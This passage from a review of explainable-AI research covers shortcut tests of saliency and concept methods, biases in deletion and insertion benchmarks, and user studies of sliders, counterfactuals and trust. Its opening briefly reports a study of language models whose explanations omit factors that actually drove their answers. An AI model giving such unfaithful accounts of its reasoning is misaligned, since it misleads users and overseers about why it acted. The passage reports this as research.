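*Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends this kind of test to language models' explanations of their own answers. It compares each concept's causal effect on the answer with how often the explanations mention that concept. If changing an applicant's gender changes the answer but the explanation never mentions gender, the explanation is unfaithful.

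### A coloured patch that gradient maps found

Researchers can control what an image network learns by planting a shortcut in its training pictures. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a small network to tell cats from dogs after adding a coloured patch to the pictures. The patch was red for cats and blue for dogs in 90% of cases. A network that used only the patch, and chose at random in the other 10%, would be right about 95% of the time. Their network was right 96.5% of the time, but only 54% when the colours were random, so it depended almost entirely on the patch.

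The saliency maps came from four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. On pictures with a red or blue patch, all four methods placed nearly all the importance on the patch rather than the animal. On pictures with a green or cyan patch, whose colour was unrelated to the animal, the maps were diffuse and gave the patch little importance. The maps therefore did not simply highlight any conspicuous square. This counts against the view that saliency always fails, but the evidence is four example pictures, with no score for the whole test set.

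Kroeger and Bindschaedler's own method sorts a layer's activations into clusters and describes each picture by the clusters it passes through. Of the 4,578 pictures that followed one path, 4,576 had a blue patch. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe this as statistical correlation, not causal evidence. A third method, which looks up the training pictures with the most similar activations, also found the shortcut. The test was therefore a tie, but it included no method that uses a causal graph or an image generator.

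It was also an easy test, because the patch was small and visible and the researchers knew what to look for. After their randomisation checks, Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. Saliency maps, concept-based methods and searches for influential training examples were all unreliable, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes wrongly suggested that a network used a shortcut.

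Causal concept explanations have this problem too, because someone who wants to measure the effect of a blurred background must first think of blur as a possible concept. A saliency map does not need a list of concepts, but if it highlights the background, it does not show whether the network responded to the blur or to the trees.

### Making the shortcut stronger

A planted shortcut can also test whether an explanation gives less weight to real concepts when a network depends on them less. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a coloured block to the training pictures, using a different colour for each class. They trained 11 classifiers, with the block in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the pictures. Classifiers that relied more on the block were less accurate on pictures without it.

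Hide and Seek proposes a method of the same name that measures the effect of hiding a concept. A vision-language model, which compares pictures with text, finds 50 pictures that show the concept and locates it in each one. The method masks that region and records how much the classifier's score falls. It then averages the changes and divides by their standard deviation, so concepts with erratic results get a lower final score.

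Tokas and colleagues averaged the size of the scores over 26 concepts for faces (CelebA) and 103 for everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff). A good method should give real concepts less importance as the shortcut grows stronger, which would produce a correlation near 1 in this table:

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
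| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |

PCBM trains a concept bottleneck model to imitate the classifier and uses the bottleneck model's weights as the explanation. Each version works with a different image encoder. The paper is inconsistent about whether it correlated the scores with accuracy on clean pictures or with the gap in accuracy between clean pictures and pictures with the block. A good method should have a positive correlation either way, but only Hide and Seek had a strong one on both datasets.

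This result favors interventions over concept directions and imitation models, but not over saliency maps, which the test didn't include. Occlusion might also have passed. If a classifier relies wholly on the block, masking a smile or a hat will probably change its output little, so any masking method should give those concepts lower scores. The test also averages over all the concepts, so a method could pass while ranking them in the wrong order.

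### Deletion and insertion scores

The most common faithfulness tests for saliency maps, deletion and insertion, do not need a known shortcut. A deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, and the classifier's score should fall quickly if the order is right. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under the score curve.

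These tests favour methods that use the same operation. Suppose a classifier's score for "bus" is 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from a dark tyre and 0.3 from a bright window. Blacking out the tyre changes nothing, because it is already dark, while blacking out the window lowers the score to 0.5. Occlusion with black therefore ranks the window first, and a deletion test with black approves of this order:

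| Colour used for deletion | Scores if the window goes first | Scores if the tyre goes first | Order that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | Window first |
| White | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | Tyre first |

Occlusion with white would rank the tyre first, and a deletion test with white would also support that ranking. Each test correctly measures the effect of the colour it uses, but neither shows how much the classifier relies on tyres in ordinary photographs.

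Some of the successes of causal methods come from tests like these, which put methods built around a different intervention at a disadvantage. ReX, for example, is built to find pixels that restore a classification, so it has an advantage in insertion tests. Interventional Shapley values had a similar advantage in Chen and colleagues' loan test, which replaced features with their averages.

The main test of Hide and Seek has the same weakness. Tokas and colleagues made their reference scores by blacking out regions that contain a concept, then compared each method's scores with them. For one network trained on faces, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.615 for Hide and Seek, 0.319 for TCAV and 0.208 for the best version of PCBM. They acknowledge that the similarity between their method and the reference might inflate its score, so they added the shortcut test. They also used the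 same reference to choose the number of pictures and the size of the masks. When they replaced SigLIP with CLIP and kept the same processing steps, Hide and Seek's correlation fell to 0.237, below TCAV's.

The benchmarks for text may favour certain methods in a similar way. People made CEBaB's reference texts by editing, and the methods that edit text performed best. T5 had even been trained on human edits from the same project. Gat and colleagues also built a second benchmark, on opinions about topics such as abortion, and found a similar pattern, but GPT-4 wrote its reference texts. In LIBERTy, a causal model generates the reference texts, and the best methods choose from other texts generated by the same model. An advantage that held across several kinds of reference text would be better evidence of faithfulness.

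### Missing comparisons

CEBaB, LIBERTy and Hide and Seek leave out saliency maps, and Cluster Paths leaves out causal concept methods, partly because the two kinds of method produce different outputs. A saliency map of a review scores its words, while the methods tested in CEBaB estimate how the prediction would change if, for example, the food were bad. Adding up the scores of the words about food would give an estimate of the effect of removing every mention of food. Estimating the effect of changing the food from good to bad would be harder, because the new words are not in the original review.

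These studies also do not test how much an incorrect causal graph worsens an explanation. In LIBERTy's model for nurses, the risk of violence before rounding includes the term 0.5(G + D). For the nurse in the example, changing the gender from male to female lowers this term by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 through the department. An explanation whose graph lacks the arrow from gender to department would miss half of this effect, even if all its other numbers were right. Toker and colleagues' four prompts come closest to such a test, but they vary the information given to a language model, not the graph a method uses in its calculations. A direct test would run the same method with the true graph, a graph learned from data and a deliberately wrong one.

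## Do people understand models better with causal factors or causal explanations?

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still confuse readers, so some researchers test models and explanations on human participants. In these experiments, people controlled an image generator much better when each slider changed a single factor than when each slider changed several. Counterfactual explanations also helped in some studies, though not always more than simpler aids. No published experiment appears to have tested how well people understand the causally related factors that causal disentanglement aims to provide.

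### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues showed people a target picture next to a picture from a generative model. Each latent variable had its own control, usually a slider, and participants had to adjust the controls until the pictures matched closely enough. They could skip a target after 30 seconds, or 45 for handwritten digits.

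Two of the datasets were simulated. dSprites contains white shapes that vary in type, size, rotation and position, and Sinelines contains curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models: one that used the true factors, a VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which has no prior on its latent variables. Nobody knows the true factors of handwritten digits, so the researchers compared several trained models there, with 15 different people for each. These are the average shares of targets that participants completed:

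| Model | dSprites | Sinelines | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 83% | not known |
| Disentangled, partly supervised | not tested | not tested | 72% |
| Disentangled, no labels | not tested | not tested | 61% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |

On the simulated data, automatic disentanglement scores rank the models in the same order. On digits, part of the best model's advantage comes from labels. Ross and colleagues trained it to separate the digit from the handwriting, and it has a control just for choosing the digit. The gap between this model and the autoencoder may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers excluded participants who didn't rebuild any digits. When they repeated the test with ten latent variables instead of five, they kept 88% of participants for the partly supervised model but only 42% for the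 autoencoder.

In smaller studies, Ross and colleagues asked 13 students to think aloud as they worked. One of them named all five true factors of dSprites almost immediately. Two of the VAE's sliders confused the same student because they moved the shape diagonally, much like the rotated factors in the section on identifiability. When participants could not work out what the sliders meant, they often just nudged them and watched whether the match improved.

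Simpler quizzes did not distinguish between the models. Another 60 people looked at a picture and used example pictures to guess whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. In one version of the quiz, people were right 81% of the time with the Sinelines autoencoder and only 65% of the time with the true factors. They could match pictures by appearance without understanding the variable. Some true factors are also hard to judge from still pictures, since a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks like an unshifted one.

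### When one slider moves several things

The slider experiment does not test causal disentanglement, because the factors in the simulated data do not cause one another. For example, enlarging a shape does not rotate it. In a model such as CausalVAE, moving the lamp's slider should also move the shadow, so one slider can change more than one factor.

The shadow formula from the first section, S = 10 + 2L + A + U, shows how this could make the task harder. Suppose the lamp L, the pendulum A and the noise U all start at 0, so the shadow's length is 10, and the target picture has L = 3, A = 1 and S = 18. A user who sets the lamp, then the pendulum, then the shadow needs only one pass. The shadow goes to 16, then 17, and the user sets it to 18. If the user instead sets the shadow to 18 first, and the model treats this as a change in U, setting the lamp and then the pendulum lengthens the shadow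 to 24 and then 25. The user then has to set the shadow again. Someone who has seen the causal graph would know to set the causes first.

The designer could instead keep all other factors fixed when a slider moves. Each slider would then be easy to learn, but users could create impossible scenes, and the sliders would no longer show the causal relations the model was built to represent.

Without the graph, users may also find it hard to tell a causal effect from a fault. If the lamp's slider changes the shadow, the model may have learned that lamps affect shadows, or it may have mixed two factors in one coordinate. Moving the shadow's slider helps to distinguish these cases, because a causal effect would leave the lamp unchanged. But a faulty model can also mix factors in one direction only. For example, its age slider might change the background while its background slider leaves age unchanged.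 Users can recognise that fault only if they know that ageing does not change backgrounds.

This kind of knowledge can also make linked factors easier to recognise. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) imagine a person who turns knobs that control real factors and watches which of a model's variables respond. Anyone who knows that heating metal changes its colour would expect the temperature knob to affect the model's colour variable too, and would hesitate to call a variable "temperature" if it had no effect on the colour variable. They argue that people can still work out which variable is which, as long as not too many factors change at once. They add that separating the factors is not enough, because a variable that depends only on temperature could still have its values scrambled so nobody could read them. They did not test any of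 this on people.

The closest evidence comes from sliders that were not designed to be causal. In *LatentGandr* (2026), several participants found an image generator's sliders less interpretable when one slider changed several features at once. *GANSlider* (2022) gave 138 people between one and ten sliders and found that previews of each slider's effect did not always make its meaning clear. Neither study shows what would happen if the extra changes followed a causal graph that users could see. Researchers usually test causal models without users. *CAUSAL3D* (2025), for example, changes one variable in CausalVAE and similar models and checks whether the related parts of the generated picture change as they should.

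In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) showed people both readable factors and a causal graph. The factors were counts of units in a strategy game, such as the number of enemy barracks, and the graph showed how they influenced one another while a trained agent played. In an exploratory study, experts found this useful for inspecting the agent's strategy. However, experts had chosen the factors, so the study provides little evidence about factors that a network has learned from pictures.

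People may also need text to help them understand a causal graph. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, gave 240 people causal graphs about education and monetary policy, with either a plain description or a story containing the same facts. They asked each person six questions, such as which variables to control for. The story's advantage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the main analysis (odds ratio 1.55, 95% interval 0.34 to 7.10), but it was significant in a different statistical model. In a separate study, 24 people could switch freely between the graph and the texts. They used the graph for an overview and turned to the texts when an arrow's direction was unclear, a mechanism was unfamiliar or several paths competed. Everyone in the larger experiment saw the graphs, so it does not measure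 how much the graphs helped.

The same difficulty affects explanations that use a causal graph. If the classifier's prediction changes when Bjøru and colleagues make a person in a photograph older, a reader who sees only the two pictures cannot tell whether the grey hair, the glasses or the wrinkles caused the change.

### Finding out what a classifier uses

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) tested whether explanations help people discover what a classifier relies on. The study used simulated pictures of two kinds of animal, both made of blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also correlated with the class, while the background and the animal's posture were not.

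Participants saw one of three aids. One showed counterfactual pictures, in which an animal gradually changed until the classifier gave the other answer. Another highlighted regions that matched concepts found automatically in the network. The baseline was just a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confident the classifier was in each class. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Of the 240 people who completed the study, the researchers analysed the answers of 192 and excluded the others for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. These are the percentages of correct answers:

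| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactuals | Concepts | Sorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0 | 45.8 | 85.9 |
| Animal's colour | Yes | 82.3 | 32.2 | 59.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3 | 32.2 | 93.0 |
| Background | No | 79.0 | 18.6 | 95.8 |
| Posture | No | 71.0 | 32.2 | 70.4 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 32.2 | 80.8 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall. They helped people find the colour bias but made them worse at ruling out the background. The counterfactual pictures changed the background very slightly, and 12 people who noticed this concluded that it mattered. In a sense they were partly right, because changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 3.9% for block shape. But unlike the effect of block shape, the background's effect had no consistent direction.

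People who saw the concepts did worse than chance. The concepts had no names, and a highlighted animal could stand for its colour, shape or posture. The result is a reason for caution about unnamed concepts shown as regions, but it may not apply to labelled factors such as those in CausalVAE.

Counterfactuals did much better against saliency maps. Mertes and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and asked 118 people, nearly all without healthcare experience, to predict its answer for 12 of them. Each participant could fade the X-ray into a counterfactual version, a LIME map or a map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the pixels by working backwards through the network. The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals in standard deviations:

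| Measure | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the network looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

The large effect on prediction may overstate understanding, because the counterfactuals could give away the answer. A counterfactual picture shows the opposite class, so if the lungs became cloudier as the participant moved the slider, the network had probably classified the original as healthy. The maps gave no such hint. The descriptions are better evidence of understanding, since participants wrote them after the prediction task. Participants who had seen counterfactuals more often mentioned cloudiness, the sign that the network had learned to detect, while those who had seen the maps often named organs or regions instead.

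*GANterfactual* had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the maps helped at all. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments that included such a group, and another group that saw maps of the visually conspicuous parts of the picture, regardless of the classifier. People who saw these uninformative maps were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanation. An unfaithful explanation can therefore mislead people, even if it only points to part of a picture.

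### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

People can like an explanation without learning much from it. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether a simulated app would judge someone to be over the alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice questions, one group read a counterfactual, for example that drinking 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only the result. All three groups then answered 40 more questions without explanations.

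| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group gave about two more correct answers in 40 than the control group, a small but statistically significant difference. It was not significantly more accurate than the "because" group, but it was clearly more satisfied and trusting. A "because" sentence names the feature that mattered but not how much it would have to change, which may be why people found it less satisfying. All groups found yes-or-no features, such as a full or empty stomach, easier to learn than numerical ones, such as body weight. Warren and colleagues note that current counterfactual methods do not account for this difference.

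Recent studies also suggest that the form of a counterfactual matters. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range. A loan applicant might learn that an income of 30,000 would have been enough, or that any income from 30,000 to 40,000 would have been. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with a control group, and only the ranges increased the trust people showed in their behaviour.

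In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could interact with counterfactuals reported more trust and better understanding than people who saw static explanations. But participants rated their own trust and understanding, and they often treated "understandable" decisions as fair. An explanation that has this effect could make an unfair system more acceptable. In the X-ray study, people who saw LIME maps trusted the network about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, although they were much worse at predicting its answers.

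### Mistaking the model for the world

The counterfactual explanation "If Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a higher salary" can be true even if buying a plant would not raise Tom's salary. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish between changing the prediction and changing the salary itself. Participants read about Tom, who wanted a higher salary. For each of nine features, such as an advanced degree, an office plant and expensive haircuts, they rated how well it predicts a high salary and whether they would recommend that Tom try it to earn more.

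In the first experiment, with 93 people, one group heard nothing about AI, another learned that an AI system had used these features to predict a low salary for Tom, and a third also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature. The third group gave significantly higher recommendations than the other two, but it did not consider the features better predictors than the second group did. The explanations therefore changed what people thought Tom should do without changing how informative they thought the features were. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for a degree or the choice of sector, which people already expected to affect salary.

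A second experiment with 271 people replicated the result and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations do not show what causes higher salaries. With the note, recommendations fell to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction.

The note worked, but it was not quite accurate, because the explanations did describe causes of the system's prediction. A more precise warning would be that buying a plant would change the prediction but might not change Tom's salary. Saliency maps and other importance scores may need a similar warning. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, describes a "causal illusion" in which users treat the features with the highest scores as the ones to change in real life. Tešić and Hahn did not include such scores, so their results do not show whether counterfactuals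 are more misleading than importance scores.

Sometimes the causal reading is correct. The app in Warren and colleagues' study used a standard formula for blood alcohol, so drinking less really would have kept John under the limit. Explanations built on a causal graph of the world, such as causal Shapley values, are also about the world as well as the model, so a general warning to ignore causal implications would hide part of the explanation. But if the graph is wrong, readers may form false beliefs about the world, and no experiment appears to have measured how often this happens.
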